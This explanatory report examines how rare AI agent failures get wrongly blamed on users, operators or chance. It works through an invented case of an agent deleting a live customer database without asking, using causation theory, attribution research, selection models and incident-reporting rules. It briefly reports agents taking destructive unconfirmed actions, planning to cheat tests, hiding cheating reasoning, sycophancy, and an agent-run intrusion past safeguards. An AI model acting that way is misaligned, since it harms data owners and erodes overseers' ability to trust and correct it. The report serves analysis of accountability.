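# Misattribution of rare AI failures to users, operators or chance

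## What it means to say that a model, a user or chance caused a failure

An AI failure is misattributed when people get its cause wrong. After an AI system does harm, they may blame the person who typed the request, the company that set the system up, the software around it or bad luck, although the model's own tendencies also played a part. They may also blame a model for a failure that any other model would have produced in its place. Both mistakes are easy to make when failures are rare, because investigators often have only one case and nothing to compare it with. Attribution matters beyond the incident because customers, investors and developers choose between models partly by the failures they count against each one.

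An invented case can show what these terms mean. A retailer uses an AI agent, a language model connected to software that lets it run commands on computers. An engineer there asks the agent to free some disk space on a test server. The agent's access key for that server also opens the live customer database, because whoever issued it months earlier did not restrict it. While the agent works, the software that manages its memory drops some older text, including the line that identified the live machine. The agent then runs into an error and, without stopping to ask, deletes a large database of customer records, which it treats as leftover test data.

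The *user* is the person who gives the AI system its task or messages, here the engineer. The *operator* is the company or person who deploys the model and sets its instructions, permissions and tools, here the retailer. The engineer works for the retailer, but writing a request and deciding what the agent can access are different acts. *Configuration* means the permissions, network access, instructions and safeguards under which the model runs, so it includes the over-broad key. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that feeds it inputs, runs its commands and manages its memory. The *model* is the trained network, usually made by another company, the developer. *Chance* covers both coincidence in the surroundings, such as a disk that filled up in the one week when the backups were broken, and randomness inside the model. Language models usually choose each next piece of text at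 random, with some options weighted more heavily than others, so the same model with the same input may ask for confirmation in one run and delete the database in the next.

### Joint causes

Proof that the key was bad does not clear the model, because the model, the user and chance can all contribute to the same failure. *Causes and Conditions*, by the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965), explains this with a house fire that experts trace to a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not enough by itself, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. It was not necessary for a fire either, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. On Mackie's account, the experts mean that the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together sufficed, that the whole set was present, and that no other sufficient set was. In his notation, the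 fire occurs if and only if (*AX* or *Y*), where *A* is the short-circuit, *X* the conditions that had to accompany it, and *Y* every other way of starting a fire.

The same analysis applies to the lost database. Either the agent's deletion command or the broad key can be *A*, and the other then belongs to *X*. Both descriptions are correct, so saying that the configuration caused the loss doesn't rule out saying that the model did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers investigators a scheme that sorts contributing factors into system factors (design and development choices), contextual factors and the agent's own cognitive errors, and treats these categories as complementary. The errors lie closest to the harm, but they arise because of the system and its context. If a malicious web page hijacks an agent, the page is a contextual factor and the failure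 to filter incoming text is a system factor, and a remedy can address both.

According to Mackie, two honest investigators often name different causes because they are asking about different ranges of cases, which he called causal fields. "What caused this man's skin cancer?" can mean why he has it now and did not have it before, and a dose of radiation can explain that. It can also mean why he fell ill when other men with the same exposure did not, which the radiation cannot explain. Similarly, a retailer comparing this week with last year, when the agent had a narrower key, will rightly point to the key, but someone comparing several models that all had the same broad key cannot use it to explain why one failed and the others did not.

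People also tend to single out whichever cause broke a rule. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) discusses an experiment about a receptionist's pens, which administrative assistants may take and professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and the receptionist later has none left for an urgent message. Both acts were needed to produce the shortage, but subjects agreed that the professor caused the problem, with an average rating of 5.2 out of 7, and disagreed that the assistant did. Hitchcock and Knobe defend this habit because naming a cause helps people find what they ought to change, and making the professor obey the rule is the more suitable remedy. An over-broad key breaks a familiar rule of computer security, whereas norms for what an agent should do after an unexpected error are much newer, so observers will probably name the key even where the model's action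 was just as necessary. Naming the key may be right for repairing the retailer's set-up, but it is a poor guide to which model the retailer should run next.

### Cause, responsibility and blame

Disputes over what caused a failure often become heated because people take "cause" to mean "blame". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) distinguishes the three notions in its title. Causation is all or nothing, while responsibility comes in degrees. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(*N*+1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor alone. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each of the six supporters has degree 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the vote is 11–0, five other votes would have to change first, so each supporter has degree 1/6.

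These degrees need not add up to one. In the retailer's case, either a narrower key or a pause by the model to ask would have saved the database, so the key and the deletion command each have a degree of 1. More fault in the configuration does not reduce the model's degree. If two overlapping permissions had both exposed the database, each permission would have a degree of 1/2, because removing only one would have changed nothing. The deletion command would still have a degree of 1.

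Blame also depends on what someone knew or should have known. Halpern's example is a firing squad of ten in which one rifle, nobody knows which, holds live bullets. Only the marksman with that rifle caused the death, but each of the ten bears a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, an engineer who could not have known that the key reached live data bears little blame for asking, and the administrator who issued the key may bear a good deal. An investigator can attribute a failure to a model without settling whether it makes sense to blame a model. When a cracked axle causes a derailment, the railway needs to know whether another make of axle would have held, even though nobody blames the axle.

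### Dispositions and triggers

Saying that the model caused a failure, in a sense that carries over to other occasions, is a claim about its *disposition*, which is how likely it is to behave in a given way in a given kind of situation. Researchers also call this its propensity. The kind of situation that brings out the behavior is the disposition's *trigger*. Philosophers apply the same two ideas to ordinary objects, but call the trigger a "stimulus condition". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts with the example of a glass that is disposed to shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it.

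Two complications in that literature, masking and mimicking, also apply well here. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material will survive a blow, and on one common view the packing masks the fragility without removing it. Narrow permissions can likewise mask an agent's inclination to delete without asking first, so a year without incident under those permissions is weak evidence about the model. Mimicking is the opposite case. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break when struck if someone who hates styrofoam heard its distinctive sound and tore it apart. Similarly, a scaffold that garbled file paths, and so turned a harmless clean-up command into the destruction of a database, would make a careful model look reckless.

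The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews an account by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman on which one thing is more disposed than another to do something if it would do it in a greater proportion of the relevant cases. This account suits language models because their behaviour varies from run to run. The standing objection is that nobody has a principled way to count and weight the cases. People who test models face the same problem, because the failure rate they report depends on which situations they test.

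A failure can be rare for different reasons. Suppose an agent causes damage in one task in 10,000. The trigger might arise in only one task in 10,000 and make the agent fail every time, or it might arise in one task in ten and make the agent fail once in a thousand of those. The overall rate is the same, but rerunning the incident would reproduce the failure immediately in the first case and probably wouldn't in the second. The second kind of failure looks like chance, and in a sense it is, because the outcome depends on randomness in the model. But the probability of failure is still a property of the model, and another model may have a lower one.

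### When a failure counts as model-caused

A *model-caused failure* is one that a safer available model would have been less likely to produce in the same situation. To test for this, several models can be given the retailer's task with the same key and the same lossy memory. If the retailer's model deletes the database in 2% of runs and a competing model does so in 0.1%, the failure counts as model-caused, however careless it was to provide the key. If every model on the market deletes the database at the same rate, say because the engineer's request named the live database by mistake, the deletion is a *background failure*.

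The definition fixes Mackie's causal field by holding the situation constant and varying only the model, which is all that varies when a customer chooses between models. A court or an insurer may instead want to know whether the model was the main cause or the only culpable party, which would require a different definition.

The definition has some awkward consequences. If all models share a dangerous tendency, the failures it produces don't count as caused by the model until someone offers a model without it. "Safer" also has to mean safer while still doing the work, because a model that refuses every task will never delete anything, which would make the comparison trivial.

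### Kelley's three questions

Social psychology offers one way to tell which kind of failure has occurred. Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people explain one another's behaviour roughly as a scientist would, by looking for what varies with it. *The processes of causal attribution* (Kelley, 1973) draws together this covariation theory. According to the theory, people consider whether others react to a thing in the same way (consensus), whether the person reacts this way only to that thing (distinctiveness), and whether the person reacts this way every time (consistency).

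Leslie McArthur's *The How and What of Why* (1972) tested the theory on Yale undergraduates, who read one-line events such as "John laughs at the comedian" and chose a cause. When they were also told that hardly anyone else laughs at this comedian, that John laughs at almost every other comedian, and that he has nearly always laughed at this one, they chose John as the cause 86% of the time, compared with 24% among students who read only the event. When they were told that almost everyone laughs at this comedian, and that John laughs at few others but nearly always at this one, they chose the comedian 61% of the time, compared with 18% among students who read only the event.

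If the model takes John's place and the situation takes the comedian's, each question becomes a test. An investigator can run a different model in the same situation, run the same model in a different situation, and repeat the original run.

| Do other models do it here? | Does this model do it elsewhere? | Does it recur? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | A broad disposition of this model |
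| Yes | No | Yes | The request, configuration or scaffold |
| No | No | Yes | A disposition of this model with a narrow trigger |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A tendency that the models share |
| Either | Either | No | Chance, or a disposition with a low rate |

The third row is easy to misread because a model that behaves well everywhere else seems not to be at fault. McArthur gives the example of Ralph, who always trips over Joan's feet when they dance, though he trips over nobody else's and nobody else trips over hers. The cause is the combination of Ralph and Joan. When the cause is the combination of a model and a situation, the failure still counts against the model for a buyer who expects to meet that situation, because another model would not have failed there.

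The last row is troublesome for rare failures. In McArthur's experiment, low consistency pushed people strongly towards "the circumstances", but a model that fails in 2% of runs will also pass most reruns. *A Probabilistic Contrast Model of Causal Induction* (Cheng and Novick, 1990) offers a better version of the test. It replaces yes-or-no answers with the probability of the effect when a factor is present minus its probability when the factor is absent. In the retailer's case, the contrast between the two models is 2% minus 0.1%, or 1.9 percentage points. That difference is small, but one model is 20 times as likely as the other to lose the database.

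People do not use the three kinds of information equally. In the answers McArthur collected, consensus accounted for about 3% of the variance, distinctiveness for 10% and consistency for 20%. When almost everyone else did the same thing, but the person also behaved that way elsewhere and did so reliably, 45% of answers still named the person. Cheng and Novick dispute that this shows a bias in reasoning. The three facts cover only some of the possible combinations of people, things and occasions, and readers may have filled in the rest from their own assumptions. In an experiment that specified more of the combinations, Cheng and Novick found unbiased inference. McArthur's participants were students judging people described in single sentences, so the percentages are weak evidence of how engineers judge software. Missing information is a bigger problem after a real failure, when the public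 typically has one model, one situation and one run, and has to guess everything else. The definition of a model-caused failure depends on what another model would have done, which corresponds to consensus, the information McArthur's students used least.

### Why the charge matters: selection between models

Some models sell, stay in service and become the pattern for later models, while others disappear. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this amounts to evolution by natural selection, which requires only variation between AI systems, retention of traits from one version to the next, and differences in how widely each version spreads. Traits can pass on without copying, because developers reuse data, training methods and designs. Systems can spread because they are useful or merely because they appear useful. Hendrycks expects competition to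 favour systems with weaker constraints, because a system that will break a rule when it can escape notice has more options than one that never will. He acknowledges economic incentives for safety but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. He also forecasts that selfish AI agents will come to dominate, but this is much more speculative than the mechanism, and attribution doesn't depend on it. Here, *selection* means only that people keep some models and drop others because of how they judge them.

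Selection of this kind can act only on what the judges see and attribute to the model. The retailer's agent finishes most jobs sooner because it does not stop to ask, and its users notice the speed and credit the model. If the same habit destroys a database and the retailer blames the key, the retailer fixes the key and renews the contract, and the habit does not count against the model. A competing model that stops to ask still looks slower, and nobody records the accidents it avoids. Blaming the model too readily also makes models harder to compare. If customers blame whichever model was running every time data goes missing, they blame the careful model for failures it could not have prevented, and its record looks more like the reckless model's than it should.

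## How spreading the blame weakens selection

An equation from evolutionary biology can show how much of the market's pressure against a harmful disposition remains when people attribute only some of the failures to the model. The derivation is original to this report but combines standard results from biology, statistics and economics. Its numbers are illustrative.

For each model, let *d* be the rate of model-caused failures per use, and *b* the rate of background failures. The attribution rate *a* is the share of model-caused failures that observers attribute to the model, and the false-attribution rate *f* is the share of background failures that they wrongly attribute to it. Observers therefore attribute *ad* + *fb* failures per use to the model, and each one reduces its future business by *L* uses. If *a* is 0.2, then for every ten database losses that a safer agent would have avoided,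 customers blame eight on the key, the engineer or bad luck.

There are reasons to expect *a* to be below 1. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), harms from AI are hard to trace to particular design choices, and responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users.

### The effect on the average failure rate

In biology, a type's fitness is the number of descendants it leaves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies this idea to AI, where the choices of developers, consumers and regulators determine which models people use, ban or copy. A model's fitness *w* can then be defined as its uses in the next period, including those of any successors that inherit its dispositions, divided by its uses now. Charges reduce fitness from *w*₀ to *w*₀ − *L*(*ad* + *fb*). If *f* and *b* are the same for every model, the background charges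 lower all models' fitness equally and can be included in *w*₀, which leaves *w* = *w*₀ − *aLd*.

The Price equation gives the change in the average of any trait as the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by mean fitness, provided each type passes the trait on unchanged. Putting in the fitness above gives:

change in mean *d* = −*aL* × Var(*d*) / mean *w*

Var(*d*) is the variance of the failure rate across all uses. It is zero when every model is equally dangerous, so the market then has nothing to select. When models differ, selection weakens almost exactly in proportion to *a*.

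Suppose two models split a market equally. One causes 1 failure per million uses and the other 3, each charged failure costs 100,000 future uses, and *w*₀ is 1. If customers charge every model-caused failure, the models keep 90% and 70% of their business. The careful model's share rises from 50% to 56%, and the average failure rate falls from 2 per million to 1.875. If customers charge only one failure in five, the models keep 98% and 94%, and the average falls only to 1.979. (The fall is a sixth as large, not a fifth, because mean fitness is higher when there are fewer charges.)

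The result is worse if the harmful habit also attracts business, as it did when the retailer's agent saved time by not asking. Let *G* be the extra business per unit of *d*. Fitness becomes *w*₀ + *Gd* − *aLd*, and the market reduces *d* only if *a* is greater than *G*/*L*. If the riskier model in the example gets six percentage points more business than its rival because it is faster, *G* is 30,000 uses and the threshold is 0.3. At an attribution rate of 0.2, the riskier model therefore gains share.

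Selection for one trait can also produce unintended ones. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), language-model agents answered arithmetic problems under market rules that rewarded either accuracy or low use of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. The agents evolved undesirable traits that the rules did not directly reward. The experiment makes the coupling plausible, but arithmetic problems are very different from work on a company's servers, so it does not indicate how strong *G* would be in practice.

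The full Price equation has a second term for traits that change as they pass from one generation to the next. A developer can train a fault out of its next version without losing customers, so *d* can fall even if customers never blame the model for its failures. But this also depends on attribution inside the company. If the developer's engineers accept that the retailer's key explains the deletion, they have no reason to retrain the model.

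### Deflecting blame as a substitute for safety

Firms can influence how often customers attribute failures to their models (*a*). Model-caused failures cost a firm *L* × *a* × *d* per use, so a 10% cut in *a* saves as much as a 10% cut in *d*. Cutting *d* takes testing and training. A firm might cut *a* by withholding logs, by writing terms of service that make the operator responsible for whatever the agent does, or by publishing incident reports that emphasize the customer's permissions. If these measures are cheaper than testing and training, the market will favor firms that use them over firms that make their models safer.

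Each kind of spending also reduces the return on the other. Preventing one model-caused failure saves a firm *aL*, so a firm that has halved *a* saves half as much from each failure it prevents. A firm with a very safe model has few failures to deflect blame for. Small cost differences could therefore lead some firms to specialise in safety and others in deflecting blame.

When *a* varies between firms, selection acts on the product *ad*. Suppose one firm's model causes 1 failure per million uses and customers blame it for 60% of its failures, while another firm's model causes 3 per million and is blamed for 20%. Both models are blamed for 0.6 failures per million uses, so neither gains on the other. If the second firm lowers its attribution rate to 10%, its model will take over the market even though it causes three times as many failures.

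Economists know this as a problem of manipulated performance measures. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes an employer who values one activity but pays according to a measure that a second, worthless activity also raises. Tying pay more closely to the measure then produces more of both. At Wells Fargo, managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank an estimated $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. Raising *L* has the same drawback because it increases the reward for deflection as well as for safety. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) similarly distinguishes a model's true values from the signals of alignment that evaluators see. It treats benchmark scores as a selection pressure because high-scoring models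 attract more use and leave more descendants.

Some measures that lower *a* are legitimate. For example, a developer that tells operators to issue keys with narrow permissions shifts blame onto those who ignore the advice, but it also prevents some deletions. Total harm falls, even though *d* stays the same because it is measured with the situation held fixed.

A more general objection is also possible: customers bear the deflected losses, so they should be willing to pay more for a model that causes fewer of them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes this for one model provider and several competing firms that use its model. Only the firms bear the cost of accidents. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, and each firm then bargains with it over an access fee. Because a safer model saves the firms money, the provider can recover part of its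 investment through the fees. It may still invest too little, since it captures only part of the benefit.

The firms in this model know how their accident costs depend on the provider's investment, but the retailer doesn't. If it believes the key caused its loss, it will see no saving in a safer model and won't pay extra for one. So fees can make up for a lack of legal liability, but not for a customer's mistaken belief about the cause. Tsoy's analysis also excludes catastrophes and covers only lower-impact errors that become steadily rarer with more safety training.

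### How many uses it takes to tell two models apart

The Price equation describes what happens on average. A customer choosing between two models has only their records, and for rare failures the records may show very little. Suppose each model gets *n* uses, one causes failures at rate *d*, the other causes none, and both suffer the same background failures. The riskier model can expect *n*(*ad* + *fb*) charges and the safe one *nfb*, a difference of *nad*. For rare, independent events the variance of a count is about equal to its mean, so the variance of the difference is *n*(*ad* + 2*fb*). Setting the expected difference equal to *z* standard deviations gives:

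*n* = *z*²(*ad* + 2*fb*) / (*ad*)²

The table takes *d* as 1 in a million, *b* as 1 in 10,000 and *z* as 2.

| What observers charge to the model | *a* | *f* | Uses needed of each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the failures it caused | 1 | 0 | about 3 million |
| A fifth of those it caused, 1% of the rest | 0.2 | 0.01 | about 220 million |
| Every failure | 1 | 1 | about 800 million |
| A random fifth of all failures | 0.2 | 0.2 | about 4 billion |

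The top row comes from a simpler calculation. With perfect attribution the safe model never receives a charge, so a single charge distinguishes the two. The chance that the riskier model gets through *n* uses without a failure is about *e*^(−*nd*), which falls to 5% when *nd* is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no failure, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. The other rows are somewhat optimistic, because at those numbers the observed difference will exceed two standard deviations only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about twice as many uses.

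Suppose observers blame the model for a fraction *a* of the failures it causes and a fraction *f* of background failures. When most of the failures they blame on the model are background failures, the number of uses needed is roughly proportional to *f*/*a*², so halving *a* quadruples it and halving *f* halves it. Observers who sort failures by cause therefore learn faster than observers who blame the model for every failure if *f* is less than about *a*². For example, observers who miss four out of five model-caused failures still learn faster if they wrongly blame the model for less than about 4% of background failures.

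Small safety improvements are hard to detect even when every failure is attributed correctly. Customers would need about 760 million uses of each model to distinguish one that causes 1 failure per million uses from one that causes 0.9, so a developer that makes its model 10% safer can't expect the difference to appear in its failure record soon.

### Too much blame and too little

Blaming a model for every failure and blaming it for none are both mistakes, but the second weakens selection more. If customers blame the model for every failure, the firm loses *L*(*d* + *b*) per use, but it still saves the full *L* for each model-caused failure it prevents. Its average incentive to prevent them is intact, and the background failures only add noise to comparisons with other models. If customers never blame the model, preventing failures saves the firm nothing, and customers can't learn which model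 is safer, no matter how many times they use each one.

However, a firm that answers for everything also bears the noise. In the example, it pays for 100 background failures for every failure its model caused. Holmström's lecture includes a formula for how strongly pay should depend on measured performance when the worker dislikes risk: 1/(1 + *r*σ²*c*″), where *r* is the worker's aversion to risk, σ² is the noise in the measure and *c*″ is how steeply the marginal cost of effort rises. The best incentive therefore gets weaker as the measure gets noisier. If a developer and a customer negotiated on this basis and could not tell the causes of failures apart, they would agree on smaller penalties, so noise would weaken the incentive after all.

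Better information about causes avoids that trade-off. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considers a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. The machine can also break down because of a part he does not control. If the owner can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when the fault was outside his control, and the owner can pay less overall for the same effort than he could without that knowledge. A log showing whether the retailer's agent received the line about the live database would serve the same purpose.

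Holmström's general result is that an extra signal improves the contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that the outcome doesn't already reveal. Even a very noisy signal of this kind has some value if it costs nothing to obtain and use. The proof relies on checking only small changes in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a different condition for cases where larger changes matter too.

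By the same reasoning, some information should not affect the charge. Holmström points out that if a policyholder's care affects only whether an accident happens, not how bad it is, a risk-neutral insurer should charge a fixed deductible for any accident and cover the rest. When the retailer's database is deleted, whether the outage lasts an hour or a year may depend entirely on the retailer's backups. If so, a customer who treats a year-long outage as stronger evidence against the model than an hour-long one is blaming the model for the quality of the backups.

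### Dividing one loss among several parties

So far *a* has meant the share of failures charged to the model. Courts and contracts can also divide the cost of a single failure, which reduces the incentive to prevent it in the same way. Suppose a developer, an operator and a scaffold maker could each spend $40,000 to prevent a $100,000 loss that would otherwise be certain. Any one of them would spend the money if it had to bear the whole loss. If they split the loss equally, each bears about $33,000, which is less than the price of prevention, so none of them acts.

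Holmström (1982) analysed this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* for partners who share what they produce, and Border (2004) explains the proof in lecture notes of the same name. When output falls and nobody can tell who shirked, deterring everyone requires cutting each partner's pay by enough to deter that partner. Those cuts add up to more than the lost output. If the partners always divide exactly what they produce, their total pay can fall only by the lost output, so no sharing rule gets all of them to make the efficient effort. The solution is to let total pay differ from output, for instance by having everyone forfeit their pay to an outsider whenever output falls short.

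Shares of compensation normally have to add up to the total loss, because the victim recovers the loss only once. Halpern's degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total. The agent's command and the broad key each had a degree of 1. Lost business doesn't have to be shared out either, since the retailer can replace the model and also discipline the administrator who issued the key, without making either response milder. A customer that excuses a model because the key was bad is dividing the consequences unnecessarily.

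In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two out of four invented cases, one of which involved data loss. The participants divided fault between the victim, the company deploying the AI system, its user and the system itself. They were then told that the system could not legally bear fault, and divided it again among the other three. In the first round, 36% blamed the system. Of the records that contained such blame, between 27% and 73% showed some of it moving to the victim or the user, depending on how the researchers counted. The study treats the deployer and the model's developer as one party, so it can't be used to estimate *a*, but it does show that blame taken off a machine does not reliably move to the company behind it.

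Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow rule of joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. A victim could recover the whole award from any one defendant at fault. Total payments would not exceed the loss, but a solvent company could have to pay all of it, which may leave other parties with little to fear. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar gap in current arrangements, where the human supervisor who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability but the designer of a faulty memory layer is not. It argues from the economics of accident law that parties who face no liability will tend to invest too little in prevention.

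Even arbitrary blame can deter shirking. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that partners who dislike risk enough, or have enough to lose, will all work properly if the contract punishes one of them at random whenever output falls short. A contract that punishes all but one works in a wider range of cases. But in this model output falls short only if somebody shirks, so when the contract works nobody is punished. AI systems can also fail when nobody has shirked, so random punishment would keep falling on firms that had done everything right.

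### When buyers know only the group's record

The public sometimes blames a failure on "AI agents" in general rather than on a particular model. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993, a working paper published in revised form in 1996) models a group whose members' individual records are only partly visible. In each period, a member meets a new partner, who may offer valuable work that requires trust or less valuable work that does not. The partner may learn that the member has cheated before, and otherwise judges the member by the group.

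In the simplest version, a member with no qualms about cheating stays honest only if the gain from cheating once is less than the chance of exposure times the discounted extra value of trusted work. If trusted work is worth 10 units more, the discount factor is 0.9 and cheating gains 2 units, the chance of exposure must be above 22%. Below that, the member gains more by cheating, even in a group that others trust. The chance of exposure plays much the same role here as *a* does in the market for models.

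Tirole also finds that a bad reputation can outlast the people who earned it. If everybody cheats for one period, the existing members keep cheating because their records are already spoiled. Newcomers are distrusted however they behave, and under some conditions they gain by cheating too, so the distrust never ends. This finding isn't about AI markets, but by analogy, a developer that releases a careful agent after a run of failures blamed on agents in general could face the same distrust, with buyers unwilling to pay extra for care they can't detect.

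This problem can be solved when someone inside the group can see individual records. Car buyers do not know who assembled their car, but the manufacturer can dismiss a worker who does poor work, and it has a reason to because buyers judge the brand. Similarly, the retailer's customers know only that the retailer lost their data, but the retailer knows which model it was running and can replace it. This works only if the retailer can tell the model's failures from its own. Tirole notes that a firm unable to observe its workers individually could not build a reputation for quality.

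### Where the assumptions fail

The formula for *n* assumes that failures are independent, but one faulty update to a scaffold may cause many failures on the same day. If background failures come in batches of ten that affect the two models independently, observers who count every failure against the model need about ten times as many uses, or 8 billion. If the same batch affects both models, comparing them cancels out its effect. Holmström recommends in his lecture judging agents against one another for this reason, when the performance of others gives information about shared conditions.

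Observers also need to know how often people used each model, but the public often sees failures without usage counts. If observers charge every failure to the model, background charges are 100 times as common as model-caused ones, so a 1% error in the usage counts can hide the whole difference between the models. With *a* at 0.2 and *f* at 0.01, hiding it would take a 20% error. More data does not help if the percentage error stays the same.

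Selection also weakens when safer models are given riskier work. Suppose buyers trust the careful model with harder jobs, so it has 102 background failures per million uses while its riskier rival has 98. If the models themselves cause 1 and 3 failures per million, and observers blame the model for every failure, the careful model is blamed for 103 and the riskier one for 101. In the Price equation, *a* × Var(*d*) becomes *a* × Var(*d*) + *f* × Cov(*b*, *d*). The added term is negative when safer models get more dangerous work, and if *f* is large it can reverse selection.

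Finally, a small *a* matters less if *L* is large. A firm that is charged for one in five of its model's failures regains the full incentive if each charge is five times as large. With *f* at 0.01, it would also pay only a twentieth as much for background failures as a firm charged for everything at the original rate. In theory, rare but severe charges based on careful attribution are better than frequent, mild charges made without any attribution. In his lecture, Holmström discusses an extreme version by the economist James Mirrlees, in which ever harsher punishments for ever rarer outcomes come arbitrarily close to the ideal incentive, and calls it extremely unrealistic. Firms have limited assets. If one charge would already bankrupt a start-up, it has nothing more to lose when the charge is five times as large.

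## Establishing what happened: the records and who may examine them

The calculations above assume that someone can sort failures by cause, which requires first establishing the basic facts of each one. For example, nobody can test whether another model would have left the retailer's database intact without knowing which model was running, what the engineer and the retailer had told it, and what its key allowed it to do. Several companies may each hold part of this information, and some of it may no longer exist.

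### The records to keep

Besides sorting the possible causes of an agent's failure, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* matches them to the information that would test them. It groups this information into activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. For the retailer, the main records would be these:

| Record | What it would show about the lost database |
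|---|---|
| The engineer's request and later messages | Whether the engineer named the live database by mistake |
| The retailer's standing instructions to the agent | Whether they told it to confirm deletions, or to finish without interrupting anyone |
| The model's exact version and settings | Which model to rerun, and whether the developer had recently changed it |
| The full text that reached the model at each step | Whether the scaffold had already dropped the line about the live machine |
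| Tool calls (the commands the model issued to other software) and their results | What the agent did, in what order, and which error came first |
| The chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it acts) | Whether the agent took the data for test files, or had doubts and went ahead |
| The permissions in force that day | What the key opened and who had issued it |

The text that reached the model is easy to overlook. The scaffold sits between the engineer and the model, so a log of what the engineer typed and what the agent did would look complete without showing that the warning never reached the model.

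Versions and standing instructions matter because companies change them without renaming the product. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made the model GPT-4o overly flattering. A user who did not know about the update could easily have blamed their own prompts for the change. Even OpenAI had trouble identifying the cause, and suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may have combined badly. A month later, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to xAI, someone had modified Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation), which nobody could have established from the conversations alone.

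A model's chain of thought can reveal a plan that its actions leave ambiguous. During one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought included an explicit plan to cheat by skipping the tests its code was supposed to pass. However, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* also cites evidence that penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the reasoning and still cheat. An investigator therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model before treating the absence of a plan to cheat in its chain of thought as evidence that it had none.

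### Why public reports seldom settle the cause

Few of these records reach the public. Incident databases depend on voluntary reports and published material, so they usually lack sensitive items such as the chain of thought. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 incidents from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. The reports were rarely consistent enough for the researchers to code which actions needed a person's approval, whether the agent persisted over time or ran in the background, and how widely it could act. The researchers therefore used two broad levels of autonomy: low, where a person takes part in each of the agent's contributions, and high, where the agent continues alone between points of contact.

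The missing properties are facts about configuration, and an investigator needs them to judge how much the retailer's key contributed to the failure and how much its model did. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on its configuration and not only on the model. Their evidence is that all 12 kinds of failure they identified occurred at both levels of autonomy but took different forms. This supports a claim about the form failures take, but it can't show how much the model contributed to any of them, because the incidents involved different models, tasks and companies, and nobody had run the same model on the same task under two configurations.

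The collections are also a poor basis for counting failures per model. The researchers checked 280 records that their search had not selected and found that 23 qualified, which implies roughly 200 more among the unchecked records. In a subset of 30 distinct incidents with "agent" in their titles, only six appeared in both collections.

Transcripts that users post online contain more of the original exchange. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gathered about 700 incidents from such posts, covering October 2025 to March 2026. A genuine transcript proves that a model did something at least once. It often includes the user's own words, which helps when someone claims that the user asked for what happened. Posts are much weaker evidence about cause, because users seldom see the operator's instructions or know what the scaffold removed, and they may crop out the earlier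 conversation. Users also post exchanges because they are striking and leave out uneventful ones, so the collection can't be used to calculate a failure rate. A rise in the number of posts could mean worse models, more users or more interest in posting.

### What reporting rules require

Regulators can demand records that companies withhold when disclosure is voluntary, but their rules differ widely in how much they require about an incident's cause. The third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI required companies to report the chain of events behind an incident and analyze its root cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* noted that the EU had not explained how to do the analysis or what information to base it on. The final code, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign it agree to describe the model outputs that led to a serious incident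 and the factors behind those outputs, including the inputs and any failure of safeguards. Such an analysis would cover the user's request and part of the configuration, but it would not have to include a comparison with another model.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to report a serious incident once they establish a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning about the incident. The link is to the system as a whole, so a provider could report correctly without determining whether the model or its scaffold caused the incident. The article does protect evidence, because until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes.

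California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires less. A critical safety incident report under that law must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model. A developer could provide all of this without knowing why the model acted as it did.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) described a break-in that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out from start to finish. The company, which hosts AI models and datasets, used more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the timeline and identify the credentials that the agents had touched, but it could not determine which model was acting or who was running it. It reported the incident to law enforcement. It considered both a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed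 and a freely downloadable model without restrictions. Both possibilities assumed that an attacker had chosen Hugging Face as a target.

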